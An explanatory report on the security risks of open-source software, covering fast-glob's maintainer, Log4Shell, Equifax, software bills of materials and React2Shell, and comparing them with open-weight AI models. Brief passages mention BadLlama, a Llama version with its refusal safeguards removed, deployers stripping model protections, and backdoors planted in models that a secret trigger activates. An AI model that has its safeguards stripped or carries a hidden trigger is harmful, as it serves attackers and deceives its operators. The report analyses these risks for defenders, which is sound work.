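# Security risks of open-source software for businesses and governments, and what they teach about open AI models

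## What open-source software and open-weight AI models are

Open-source software is software whose authors publish its source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Source code is the text that programmers write, in a language such as C or JavaScript, before a computer turns it into a form it can run. Companies that sell closed software usually ship only the runnable form, which customers can use but can hardly read or change. Nearly every company and public body now runs open-source code, mostly as ready-made components that developers build into larger products. Since Meta released its Llama 2 model in 2023, AI companies have also made many large models available for download, and some call these models open source too.

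### Licences and the freedoms they grant

Copyright normally forbids people to copy or alter someone else's program, so open-source software needs a licence that lets them. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, started the GNU Project in 1983, when companies were closing off code that programmers had once shared. According to the R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, the project's General Public License of 1989 put four freedoms into legal form: to run a program for any purpose, to study and adapt it, to share copies, and to share one's own changes. The licence also contained a condition, known as copyleft, that anyone who distributes an altered version must keep it open. Linus Torvalds chose this licence for Linux. Other licences, such as the MIT licence, have no copyleft and let a company use the code in a closed product as long as it keeps the copyright notice.

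The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves licences, maintains the usual test of whether a licence counts as open source. Its *Open Source Definition* (2006) has ten criteria. Clause 2 requires source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", which rules out deliberately scrambled code. Clause 3 requires the licence to let people alter the software and distribute their versions. Clauses 5 and 6 forbid a licence to discriminate against any person, group or field of work, so a project's maintainer (a person who decides what changes enter it and who issues its releases) cannot use the licence to shut out a criminal gang or a hostile intelligence service. The maintainer also has no list of users to warn when something goes wrong, because nobody had to ask for a copy.

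### One component's route into a ministry

Take fast-glob, a small JavaScript component that finds files by pattern. Given `src/**/*.js`, it returns every JavaScript file in the folder `src`, however deeply nested. Its maintainer, Denis Malinochkin, publishes each version on npm, a package registry, which is a public service from which developers download components. npm's page for *fast-glob* gives the licence as MIT, lists a single collaborator and counts about 70.9 million downloads a week. (That figure measures traffic more than users, since automated systems fetch the same package again and again.)

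When a developer at a bank types `npm install fast-glob`, npm downloads fast-glob's 55 files, which total less than 100 kilobytes. It also downloads micromatch, a separate component that fast-glob uses for pattern matching. Micromatch is a dependency of fast-glob, meaning that fast-glob needs it to work. For the bank's program, micromatch is an indirect dependency, one that another component brought in, and the developer may never have heard of it. Fast-glob can also reach the bank this way, as part of a larger tool. The bank then puts its finished product into service with all these components inside.

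The security firm Hunted Labs found the open-source component fast-glob in at least 30 pre-built software packages at the US Department of Defense, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Russia-based Yandex employee oversees open-source software approved for DOD use* (2025). People familiar with the matter told the outlet that fast-glob was also in Iron Bank, the Pentagon's vetted repository of software building blocks. Malinochkin, who oversees fast-glob, lives in Russia and works for Yandex, a large Russian technology company, though fast-glob has never been part of his job there.

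Hunted Labs knew of no malicious code in the component, and Malinochkin told Nextgov/FCW that nobody had ever asked him to manipulate it. The firm worried that one man controlled the releases and that the Russian state could pressure him. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, agreed, but he is not a disinterested source, because he is a president at an incubation firm whose portfolio includes Hunted Labs. The case is evidence of dependence, not of an attack. A defence ministry had approved code that a stranger maintained in his own time, and an outside firm had to point out who he was.

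A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. Publicly known vulnerabilities receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. CVE-2023-48022, for example, is a vulnerability in Ray, an open-source framework for running large-scale machine-learning work. An exploit is the program or method that turns a flaw into an attack. In a March 2024 campaign, exploits for the Ray flaw let attackers steal credentials, control servers remotely and corrupt AI models. The campaign exposed thousands of companies, according to the R Street Institute. The institute counts this among the risks of open-source AI, although Ray is ordinary software and the flaw was in its code, not in any model. A patch is a change that removes a flaw, but each user must install it. If Malinochkin fixed a flaw in fast-glob 3.3.3 by releasing version 3.3.4, a bank still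 using 3.3.3 would remain exposed.

Upstream means the original project, and downstream means the products and copies that others build from it. Fast-glob, for example, is upstream of the Pentagon's packages. Downstream developers can also send improvements upstream. Intel and AMD regularly send the Linux project changes that support their own chips, which benefits everyone who uses Linux (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Open-Access AI*, 2024). A fork is a copy that someone develops separately from the original. Google forked Linux to make Android.

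### Weights, data and pipeline

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training process sets these numbers, not a programmer. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them until the model predicts a vast quantity of text well. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The weights are about 16 million times the file size of fast-glob.

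Open-weight models are distributed much like open-source components, though the files are far larger. Moonshot put K3's files on Hugging Face, a hub that hosts models much as npm hosts software components. Willison found seven providers already selling access to K3 through one online marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A bank can therefore use the model without dealing with Moonshot. In November Moonshot published a successor of the same size, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also on Hugging Face, and Huawei announced software support for running it on Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

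People alter a downloaded model mainly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Nobel and colleagues imagine engineers fine-tuning a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes like him. They also mention a real case, BadLlama, which is a version of Meta's Llama without the safeguards (training or filters) meant to make it refuse harmful requests.

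Weights are only one of the things a developer can publish. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, separate three:

- Open weights: the trained parameters, which let anyone run the model on their own machines, inspect it and fine-tune it.
- Open data: what the model learned from at every stage of training, including any text that other models generated for it. A list of links can count if outsiders could largely rebuild the collection from it, though links die and licences change.
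- Open pipeline: the code and documentation for preparing the data and for training, testing and running the model. Developers differ on how much else belongs here, such as training logs or half-trained versions.

Developers can publish any combination of a model's components, but most models fall into one of three groups. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus are closed, and customers can use them only through the company's servers. Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Mistral Large 3 come with weights and little else. A small number, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and the Swiss model Apertus, are fully open, meaning that their developers publish the weights, data and pipeline. Zingg and colleagues point out that even fully open models may be trained partly on text from a closed model, whose training outsiders cannot examine.

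### Why the name "open source" is in dispute

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calls Llama open source and has compared it to Linux. Critics object to that label for two different kinds of reasons, only one of which matters much for security.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires every user to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, and requires a company to request a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Nobel and colleagues found that the user threshold breaks clause 5 of the Open Source Definition and that the use policy breaks clause 6. The Open Source Initiative came to the same view in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, and also objected that newer versions shut out people in the European Union. Meta kept both the threshold and the use policy in its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*.

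The licence for Kimi K3 is looser. Moonshot AI grants, free of charge, the right to use, copy, modify and sell the model, in words close to those of the MIT licence, but it sets conditions for some commercial users. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group takes in more than $20 million in any twelve months, needs a separate agreement before any commercial use. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

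Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions, so a ministry that runs K3 for its own staff doesn't have to meet either, while a large bank that builds it into a customer app may have to show the name. Both get the model "as is", with no warranty and no one to sue if it fails. Willison gives Moonshot credit for always saying "open weight" rather than "open source".

A company could fix most of these defects by rewriting a few paragraphs. The other objection is more fundamental because it concerns what the developer withholds. Clause 2 requires the form in which a programmer would prefer to make changes, and Nobel and colleagues argue that weights alone do not meet this requirement. People can fine-tune a model with its weights, but without the training data they cannot retrain it from the start or change its basic design, so nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.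 Nobel and colleagues consider even the word "fork" wrong for a fine-tuned model, since its makers still depend on the original developer for any fundamental change.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* on AI is less strict about data. The organisation says training data is not equivalent to source code, because practitioners who modify a finished model do not necessarily use it. Its Open Source AI Definition therefore requires the parameters, the complete code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Developers may withhold data that they cannot legally share, such as medical records. Zingg and colleagues consider this standard too lax, but most popular models still fail to meet it. When volunteers tested the draft definition, OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and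 Mixtral did not.

The missing data and code matter more for security than the licence terms, because their absence limits what a bank can learn about a model and what it can fix. A restriction on use stops only those who intend to obey it. The argument over forks, whether or not it is right, makes little difference to security, because a fine-tuned copy may be a poor basis for a rival to Llama and still circulate beyond the original developer's control.

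### Harms the operator wants and harms the operator does not

The protection a developer can build into a published model depends on who runs it. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, a July 2024 post by open-source specialists at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), divides the harms of such models into those the deployer seeks and those the deployer wants to avoid. The deployer is the person or organisation that operates the model. Some deployers use a model to carry out cyberattacks or to make sexual images of people without their consent. A power company that uses a model, by contrast, would want to avoid a vulnerability in it.

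The remedies depend on whether the deployer wants the harm. A deployer who wants it will try to remove any safeguards, and CISA concedes that malicious deployers will get round many protections. Other defences are therefore needed. Developers can leave certain material out of the training data, and the makers of other software can build it so that common attacks fail, whether a person or an AI launches them. A deployer who wants to avoid the harm, such as a power company, will install fixes and leave filters on, so CISA thinks protections inside the model are more practicable in this case. It also hopes that open training data would let outsiders check for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model and that a secret trigger activates. Zingg and colleagues doubt this, because outsiders cannot currently confirm that a set of weights came from the data published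 with it.

The distinction depends on whether the operator intends the harm. If someone coaxes a bank's chatbot into giving instructions for fraud, the bank is the operator, and it wanted to prevent that harm. But if that person downloads the model and runs it at home for the same purpose, they are the operator and intend the harm, and the bank's settings have no effect.

Ordinary open-source software can also cause both kinds of harm, though in different proportions. The fear about fast-glob concerns unwanted harm, since the Pentagon wants to search for files without being spied on. Published hacking tools can cause harm that their users want. Security specialists argued about these tools for decades before most concluded, according to CISA, that publishing them helps defenders more than attackers. Public debate about open models has dealt mostly with malicious operators, but a bank or ministry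 choosing a model has at least as much reason to worry about harms the model could cause it.

Fast-glob, an open-source package, consists of a few dozen files that a programmer can read in an afternoon, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, is a very large set of numbers produced by training. Anyone may copy either of them, change the copy and share it, and neither Malinochkin nor Moonshot can recall the copies. Which security risks does this freedom create for businesses and governments that rely on open-source code, and which of those risks also apply to open weights?

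## How one flaw in a shared component reaches thousands of products

Fast-glob is a direct dependency of the bank's program because the developer asked for it by name, while micromatch, which came along with it, is an indirect one. In real products, most components are indirect. In its *2026 OSSRA Report*, Black Duck, a security company that audits other companies' software, counted an average of 1,180 open-source components per application and put the indirect share in a typical codebase at 64%. By that measure, nobody at the company chose about 750 of the components in an average application.

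Organisations lose track of these components when the developer who installed them changes jobs, or when suppliers deliver software without a list of its components, as they often do. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) adds another reason, an "ownership vacuum". When someone announces a flaw in an indirect dependency, it may be unclear which team has to fix it, or even which service contains it. Sonatype runs Maven Central, the main registry for Java components, and sells tools for managing components, so it gains if customers find this alarming. But US government investigators heard much the same from the organisations they interviewed about Log4Shell, the case described below.

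### The arithmetic of many components

Suppose each of n components has a chance p of containing a serious flaw, and a flaw in one doesn't change the chance of a flaw in another. The chance that a single component has no serious flaw is 1 − p, so the chance that none of the n components has one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of a product's 200 components has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the product has about an 87% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99^200). With just 69 components, a flaw is more likely than not. If every maintainer halved the rate to 0.5%, the product with 200 components would still have a 63% chance. At Black Duck's average of 1,180 components, even a 0.1% rate leaves a 69% chance of at least one serious flaw. Choosing components carefully helps, but a company with a large product should expect serious flaws in it and prepare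 to respond to them.

Flaws in real components are correlated, because components often share an author, copied code, or a deeper dependency. Within one product, this correlation lowers the chance of having any flaw but raises the chance of having several at once. If all 200 components were always either flawed or sound together, the chance of any flaw would fall back to 1%, the same as for a single component, but all 200 would then be flawed at once.

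The assumption hides more when many organisations use the same component. Imagine 1,000 companies that each need a piece of software with a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If each company writes its own, about ten of them will have a flaw, and the ten flaws will differ. If all of them use the same component, there is a 99% chance that nobody has a problem and a 1% chance that all 1,000 have the same problem on the same day. The average is ten companies either way. Sharing makes the worst day far worse, because one method of attack works on a thousand targets and every company needs the same few specialists that weekend. (It may still be the better bet, since 1,000 companies writing their own versions would probably make more mistakes than one experienced team.)

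### Log4Shell

The worst case came in December 2021, with a flaw in Log4j, a shared Java component. A flaw in another such component had let attackers into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, but the Log4j event was much larger. Most of what the public knows about it comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board, a panel of senior US officials and private-sector security experts, consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals but could not compel anyone to answer.

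A logging library records events in a program, such as a user login, a failed payment or a missing file. Programmers read these records to find errors, and security staff read them to spot intruders. Log4j is a logging library for Java programs, maintained by volunteers under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. Developers downloaded it 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, and almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it.

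Log4j could also replace placeholders in a log message with values, such as a setting of the machine it was running on. In July 2013 a community member asked for a new kind of placeholder and supplied the code, which the maintainers reviewed and accepted. The new placeholder let Log4j look up a value through a Java directory service, which could contact other computers.

Log4j handled placeholders the same way no matter who wrote them, and logs contain a lot of text written by outsiders, such as the name a visitor types into a login box. A visitor who entered a suitable placeholder instead of a name could make the server fetch code from a machine of the visitor's choosing and run it, all without a password. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) attributes the vulnerability mainly to a design failure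 rather than an ordinary coding error.

This code was public for eight years, and anyone could have read it. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, speakers demonstrated how attackers could run code through such directory lookups. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right security experience could have caught the problem in 2013, but the volunteers who ran the project lacked the resources for one. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security testing would have missed it.

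The Board reconstructed what happened once somebody did notice:

- **24 November 2021:** a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reports the flaw to Apache by email.
- **29 and 30 November:** Apache's developers start discussing a fix on the project's public pages.
- **1 December:** a technology company records the earliest known use of the flaw, which it takes to be testing of the engineer's own demonstration.
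- **5 and 6 December:** Apache adds the fix to the public code and posts a trial release, without a security warning.
- **9 December:** BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posts a partly obscured picture of a working exploit on the messaging service WeChat. The Alibaba engineer alerts Apache, and reports of attacks appear on Twitter.
- **10 December:** Apache releases version 2.15.0 earlier than planned and publishes the flaw as CVE-2021-44228. US government analysts give it a severity score of 10 out of 10.
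- **14 December:** the internet company Cloudflare counts 400 attempted attacks a second.

The engineer had followed coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to the maintainers and publishing it only after an agreed time. Apache thought it impractical to keep the details secret because so many organisations used Log4j, so it developed the fix in the open. For ten days, anyone watching the project could see that its developers were fixing a security flaw. The Board thought it reasonable to guess that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, worked out the flaw from the trial release, but could not verify this. It advised projects to treat a visible fix as public disclosure and to issue the warning at the same time.

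Attackers and researchers began scanning for vulnerable machines almost at once. One company told the Board that scanning jumped less than two hours after publication. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (2022), which traced the scanners, found that scanning began on the day of disclosure and spiked about a week later. Much of it came from security firms and researchers checking who was exposed, and many defenders could not tell them from attackers.

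The Board was also worried about the engineer's treatment. Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their own products to a ministry within two days, and Alibaba told the ministry about the Log4j flaw 19 days after telling Apache. News outlets reported that the ministry then suspended Alibaba from a partnership that shares threat information, though the Board could not confirm the reason. The Board feared that early reports could give the Chinese state time to exploit a flaw before a patch existed, and that punishing Alibaba would discourage other researchers from going to maintainers first. Open-source projects are vulnerable to such discouragement because their volunteers depend heavily on strangers to report flaws.

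### Finding Log4j was harder than fixing it

Programs that used Log4j directly often needed only a small repair. Their developers updated the library or, as a stopgap, deleted the one file that contained the dangerous feature. But they first had to know that their program contained Log4j. Apache had no list of users to warn, and developers had also embedded Log4j inside other components, where common scanning methods had trouble finding it.

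James Wetter and Nicky Ringland, two researchers at Google, found 35,863 Java packages on Maven Central that used defective versions of Log4j, more than 8% of the registry, SecurityWeek reported. A major Java flaw typically affects about 2%, according to The Record's *Google: More than 35,000 Java packages impacted by Log4j vulnerabilities*. For over 80% of the affected packages, Log4j was an indirect dependency. Most had it five levels down the dependency chain and some had it nine levels down, as Google's analysis is quoted in *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability (Google)* (corbet, 2021).

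A flaw several layers deep can take longer to fix because each layer often has to be updated in turn. Suppose a bank's program uses component A, which uses B, which uses Log4j. B's maintainer first releases a version with the repaired Log4j, then A's maintainer releases a version with the new B, and only then can the bank update A in the normal way. If one volunteer maintainer is absent, everyone who depends on that component may have to wait. A bank that had bought a finished product containing Log4j had to wait for the supplier to update it. In the meantime, organisations filtered suspicious requests, stopped their servers from contacting outside machines, or disconnected the servers altogether.

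Researchers who were now examining Log4j closely found further flaws, and Apache issued three more upgrades by 28 December, so many teams had to start again. CISA compiled a public list of affected products and on 17 December gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the problem. One cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, equivalent to about sixteen people working full time for a year. Such efforts delayed other work, including the repair of other vulnerabilities. The organisations that coped best were among the few that already knew where they used Log4j.

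### How much damage, and for how long

In July 2022 the Board reported that it knew of no significant Log4j-based attack on critical infrastructure. It also found that, "somewhat surprisingly", attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted. The Board acknowledged that this evidence was weak, because many organisations did not record such attacks, reporting was mostly voluntary, and nobody kept a central register. It did hear of attacks by state-backed groups and of ransomware cases, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment.

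A case made public four months later shows why the caution was justified. CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022) reports that attackers used Log4Shell to enter a US federal agency through an unpatched VMware Horizon server, installed cryptocurrency-mining software and moved through the network. CISA investigated at the agency from mid-June to mid-July 2022, so its work was under way when the Board published its findings on 11 July. The Board's statement was about significant attacks on critical infrastructure, and the breach does not contradict it. However, VMware was one of the companies that had declined or failed to answer the Board's questions.

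The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Download figures so far support that prediction. Sonatype found that 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 were of vulnerable versions, and SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* gives 13% for 2024. In 2025 the share was again about 13%, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads, and it ranged from 8% in France and Brazil to 29% in India. IT Pro's *The open source ecosystem is booming thanks to AI* puts the 2025 count of vulnerable downloads at 42 million. *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the share had fallen to one in ten by December 2026, which still meant millions of downloads a month.

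These are downloads, not installed copies. The count rises each time an automated system fetches the library for its nightly rebuild of a forgotten program, but it misses a server set up in 2020 and left untouched since. Evidence from running programs gives a similar figure, however. The firm Contrast Security found vulnerable Log4j builds in 12% of Java applications in late 2024, according to IT Pro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*, though that figure also comes from a security vendor.

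Attackers still search for servers vulnerable to Log4Shell. Singh and colleagues monitored 209 unused internet addresses in India, which no legitimate visitor has any reason to contact, and recorded 704,407 connections carrying Log4Shell attacks between December 2021 and October 2025. Six addresses in Poland sent more than half of them, nearly all in 2023, so the total is a poor guide to the number of attackers. A few persistent operators now do most of the scanning, but any one of them could find a vulnerable server.

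### How many known flaws a typical product contains

Log4j is one of more than a thousand components in an average application. Between November 2024 and October 2025, Black Duck audited 947 commercial codebases (a codebase is all the code that makes up a customer's software) and found open-source components in 98% of them. The mean number of known vulnerabilities per codebase was 581, up from 280 in the previous audit.

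The median, meaning the count for the codebase in the middle when all are ranked, rose far less than the mean, from 59 to 78, or about a third. The median is the better guide to an ordinary product because codebases with very high counts pull up the mean. For example, five codebases with 20, 50, 78, 100 and 2,657 vulnerabilities would have the same median as Black Duck's sample and the same mean, 581, though four of them have 100 or fewer. The worst codebase in the audit had 38,998 vulnerabilities, enough to add 41 to the mean by itself, while 13% of codebases had none.

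The doubling of the mean also has less to do with new dangers than it seems. Black Duck counts a vulnerability again each time the same component turns up in another part of the codebase. Its figures allow a rough breakdown:

| Average per codebase | Previous audit | 2026 report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source components | 911 | 1,180 | +30% |
| Distinct vulnerabilities per component | 0.17 | 0.20 | +19% |
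| Times each distinct vulnerability appears | 1.8 | 2.5 | +35% |
| All vulnerabilities counted | 280 | 581 | +107% |

So codebases contained more components and more duplicates, while the number of distinct flaws per component rose modestly. Some of the rise in flaws per component comes from a change in reporting. In early 2024 the team behind the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began issuing its own CVE numbers, and the yearly total for the kernel went from 290 to over 3,500. Black Duck acknowledges that this added hundreds of vulnerabilities to some codebases without any change in their code. The share of codebases with a critical-risk vulnerability fell from 48% to 44%.

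Black Duck sells audits and scanning tools, and its report promotes them and disparages rival products. The report also links the growth of codebases to AI coding assistants, but its evidence is mainly that both increased in the same years. These are reasons to look at Black Duck's median and critical-risk figures before the headline about doubling, though they don't make the counts wrong.

The sample is also unrepresentative. It includes software from 197 mergers and acquisitions, and the other audits were for regulatory compliance or internal risk checks. Companies for sale are not typical. Some may have grown fast and neglected maintenance, while others may have cleaned up their code for the buyer, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Enterprise software firms supplied 415 of the 947 codebases, and government is not among the 17 sectors. The mix of companies also changes from year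 to year, so the rise from 280 to 581 does not show that any particular product got worse.

The broad finding that most organisations run software with known flaws does not depend on this sample. Black Duck found at least one known vulnerability in 87% of codebases, and the monitoring company Datadog (2026) found at least one known, exploitable vulnerability in the live services of 87% of organisations. (The match with the 87% in the worked example is a coincidence.)

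### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The entry for fast-glob would give its name and version, and a good list would also show that it brought in micromatch. The supplier's tools can generate the list when they assemble the product. The customer stores it and compares it with databases of known vulnerabilities. A ministry with usable SBOMs for all its software could have searched them on 10 December 2021 for Log4j versions older than 2.15.0 and had a list of affected products within minutes.

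The Board spoke to organisations that already used SBOMs, but none reported using them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. Suppliers described the same fields in different ways and left out version numbers, so customers could not automate the search. The Board still recommended that developers ship SBOMs and improve them over time, and governments have begun to demand them from suppliers.

Standard formats can fix inconsistent fields, but an SBOM is only as complete as the search used to build it. Black Duck identified 84% of components from package managers and the files where developers declare their dependencies. It needed deeper analysis to find the other 16%, such as pasted-in code or components that came without source. Black Duck sells that deeper analysis, but the gap is plausible because a tool that reads only declarations will miss undeclared components.

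Even a complete software bill of materials (SBOM) has limits. Before 24 November 2021, it would have shown that a product contained Log4j, but no vulnerability database would have flagged the flaw. Once a flaw is public, matching an SBOM against a database shows only that the product contains the affected component. The product may never use the vulnerable part, or may run where outsiders cannot reach it. When someone reported a new way to run code through Log4j in 2026, Sonatype's *A Reported Log4j RCE Is More Complicated Than It Looks* drew attention to this difference between technical possibility and operational risk.

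The customer also needs an inventory of its own systems to know which machines run the product. Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026), a guide for Java developers to a later flaw, follows the problem from the packaged software to the running machine and points out where scanners stop.

An SBOM also contains little information about the people behind a component. The Pentagon could have had a complete and accurate SBOM that listed fast-glob and still not have known who maintained the package.

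## Why known flaws stay unpatched, and how altered copies add to the delay

Even if a ministry knows which of its systems contain a flawed component, it is still exposed until it installs the fix. Several other organisations may have to act before it can do so.

### The route of a patch

When someone reports a flaw in PHP, an open-source programming language that runs many websites, the developers first fix the code on the project's main branch, where they do new work. Most users instead run releases, which are numbered versions published from time to time, so the developers must then put the fix into a release. Many users stay on an old release because a new one might break their programs. For these users, projects often maintain a separate stable branch for each old version and add security fixes to it, as *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches*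 (2022) describes. Copying a fix into an older version is called backporting.

Many organisations get PHP from a distributor such as Red Hat, which packages open-source components to work together and supports them for years. Distributors also backport fixes to older versions, which can confuse their customers' scanning tools. CyberDefenders' *Backporting* gives the example of CVE-2014-3670, a flaw in how PHP read image data. Customers could move to a fixed PHP 5.4, which might break their applications, or install Red Hat's repaired copy of PHP 5.3. That copy was still labelled 5.3, so a scanner that read only version numbers would report a flaw that Red Hat had already removed.

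A supplier that sells a hospital booking system built on PHP, for example, must then rebuild its product with the fixed version, test it and send it out. The hospital tests the new version and installs it, perhaps on a night when it can stop the system. Four steps follow the first correction: the release, the distributor's version, the supplier's update and the hospital's installation. If each takes a week, the hospital remains exposed for four weeks after the correction. If the supplier has gone out of business, the fix may never arrive.

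With much closed software, one company writes, tests and sends out each update, and the user mostly just accepts it, as with Microsoft Windows. Synopsys, which then owned Black Duck, called this a "push" model and open source a "pull" model, because open-source users must find, download and install new versions themselves. The maintainers of jQuery, a component for web pages, fixed one flaw almost as soon as it became public in May 2020. In Black Duck's 2022 audits, 43% of the codebases that contained jQuery still had that flaw.

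Whether patches arrive automatically depends more on the service provided with the software than on its licence. A distributor can push open-source updates to its customers, and many closed server products need an administrator to install each patch.

Teams also sometimes delay updates on purpose, because an update may break something or because they judge that the flaw poses little danger where the software runs. A new version may even contain malicious code. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* warns of this and finds that half of organisations use some library versions within a day of release. A company can let ordinary updates wait a few days and install urgent security fixes at once, but someone has to decide which updates are urgent.

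### Equifax

Equifax, one of the three large American credit-reporting agencies, could have patched the flaw in its website nine weeks before thieves began taking data through it. The flaw, CVE-2017-5638, was in Apache Struts, an open-source framework for building Java web applications, and it let attackers run commands on a server. The Apache Software Foundation announced the flaw and released a patch on the same day, 7 March 2017 (AIwire, 2017).

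The US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, issued a warning the next day. On 10 March unidentified outsiders scanned Equifax's systems and found a vulnerable server, which hosted the portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They got in and confirmed that they could run commands, but took no data, according to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018). GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, relied largely on what Equifax and its consultant told it.

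Equifax's security team received the warning on 9 March and forwarded it to more than 400 employees, with an order to patch within 48 hours. The mailing list was out of date, and the employee responsible for the vulnerable part of the portal did not get the message. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that nobody checked whether staff had carried out the order. Within about a week Equifax scanned its network for remaining copies of the flawed software, but the scanner was misconfigured and missed the portal. An accurate inventory of which systems ran which software could have exposed the gap, but Equifax did not have one.

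Attackers began stealing data on 13 May, in what GAO treats as a separate incident from the March intrusion. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords in one data store and used them to get from the portal's three databases into 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries and sent the results out in small encrypted batches.

Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but the device's digital certificate had expired, so the traffic passed through unchecked. According to GAO, the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) puts the lapse at 19 months. The signs of intrusion became visible on 29 July, after an administrator replaced the certificate. Equifax took the portal offline the next day and told the public about the breach on 7 September.

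The count of victims kept changing because many of the stolen records were incomplete. Equifax first estimated 143 million Americans, then raised the figure to 145.5 million after finding that one query it had thought empty had returned data. In March 2018 it identified another 2.4 million people with partial driver's licence details, some of whom it had already counted. The FTC later put the total at about 147 million. GAO also mentioned nearly 1 million people outside the United States, but *Financial watchdog fines Equifax Ltd £11 million*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, gives about 13.8 million in the UK alone.

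Equifax agreed in July 2019 to pay at least $575 million, or about $4 for each American affected. According to the FTC (2019), $300 million was for a consumer fund, $175 million for states and territories and $100 million for civil penalties, with up to $125 million more if the fund ran short. Britain's data-protection regulator had fined Equifax's UK subsidiary £500,000 in 2018, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it about £11.2 million in October 2023, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA fines Equifax Ltd £11m following 2017 cyberattack of US parent* (2023).

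Apache, which had an interest in defending its open-source software, blamed Equifax for failing to install the update. But the Republican staff of the House committee also faulted Equifax. After a 14-month investigation, they called the breach "entirely preventable" and criticised unclear lines of authority between the people who set security policy and those who ran the systems.

Open source contributed to the breach. Many companies used Struts, so attackers could use one method against them, and the public patch helped attackers find that method. Apache could address its warning only to "all Struts 2 developers and users", so each company had to work out whether it used Struts. The outdated mailing list, the badly configured scanner, the expired certificate and the readable passwords were Equifax's own failures. The last two would have helped attackers just as much if they had broken in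 through closed software.

Updates from a vendor might not have saved Equifax either. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017, and the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disable hospitals and companies on 12 May, the day before the theft at Equifax began. Like Equifax, those victims had about two months to install a fix.

Even if Equifax staff had followed the company's order to patch within 48 hours, the portal might have stayed vulnerable until 11 March, a day after outsiders first scanned it. The patch would still have closed the hole long before the theft, though those outsiders could have got back in if they had already created another way in.

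### React2Shell and the race after a patch

Outsiders reached Equifax three days after the patch came out, and the patch may have helped them. An attacker who compares the old code with the new can see which lines the developers corrected and work out what input the old code mishandled. Attackers can do the same with closed software by comparing the compiled files, but this takes more skill and time. Open-source maintainers cannot avoid the problem, because they have to publish the corrected code before anyone can install it.

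React is an open-source library, originally from Meta, for building web pages. On 3 December 2025, its developers published a fix for CVE-2025-55182, soon nicknamed React2Shell. The flaw was in React Server Components, a feature that runs part of a website's code on the server. The server unpacked data from visitors' requests unsafely, so a visitor could run code on the server by sending a crafted request, without logging in. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 for severity and affected applications in their default configuration. The React team withheld the technical details until users had time to update, but the corrected code was already public.

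Attackers were at work within hours. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* records scanning and attempted break-ins that day, some from infrastructure associated with Asian threat groups. Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025) reports that Amazon's security staff also saw attempts by groups linked to the Chinese state, and that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, caused a widespread outage while hurrying to block the attacks.

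These cases show that a 48-hour patching deadline like Equifax's can be too slow for a flaw that is easy to exploit and reachable from the internet. They don't establish that exploitation is getting faster, since scanning for Log4Shell also began within hours in 2021.

Users who patched promptly soon had to patch again. React (2025) announced on 11 December that researchers trying to bypass the first fix had found two more flaws. One could let an attacker disable a server, and the other could expose source code. The first fix still stopped attackers from running their own code.

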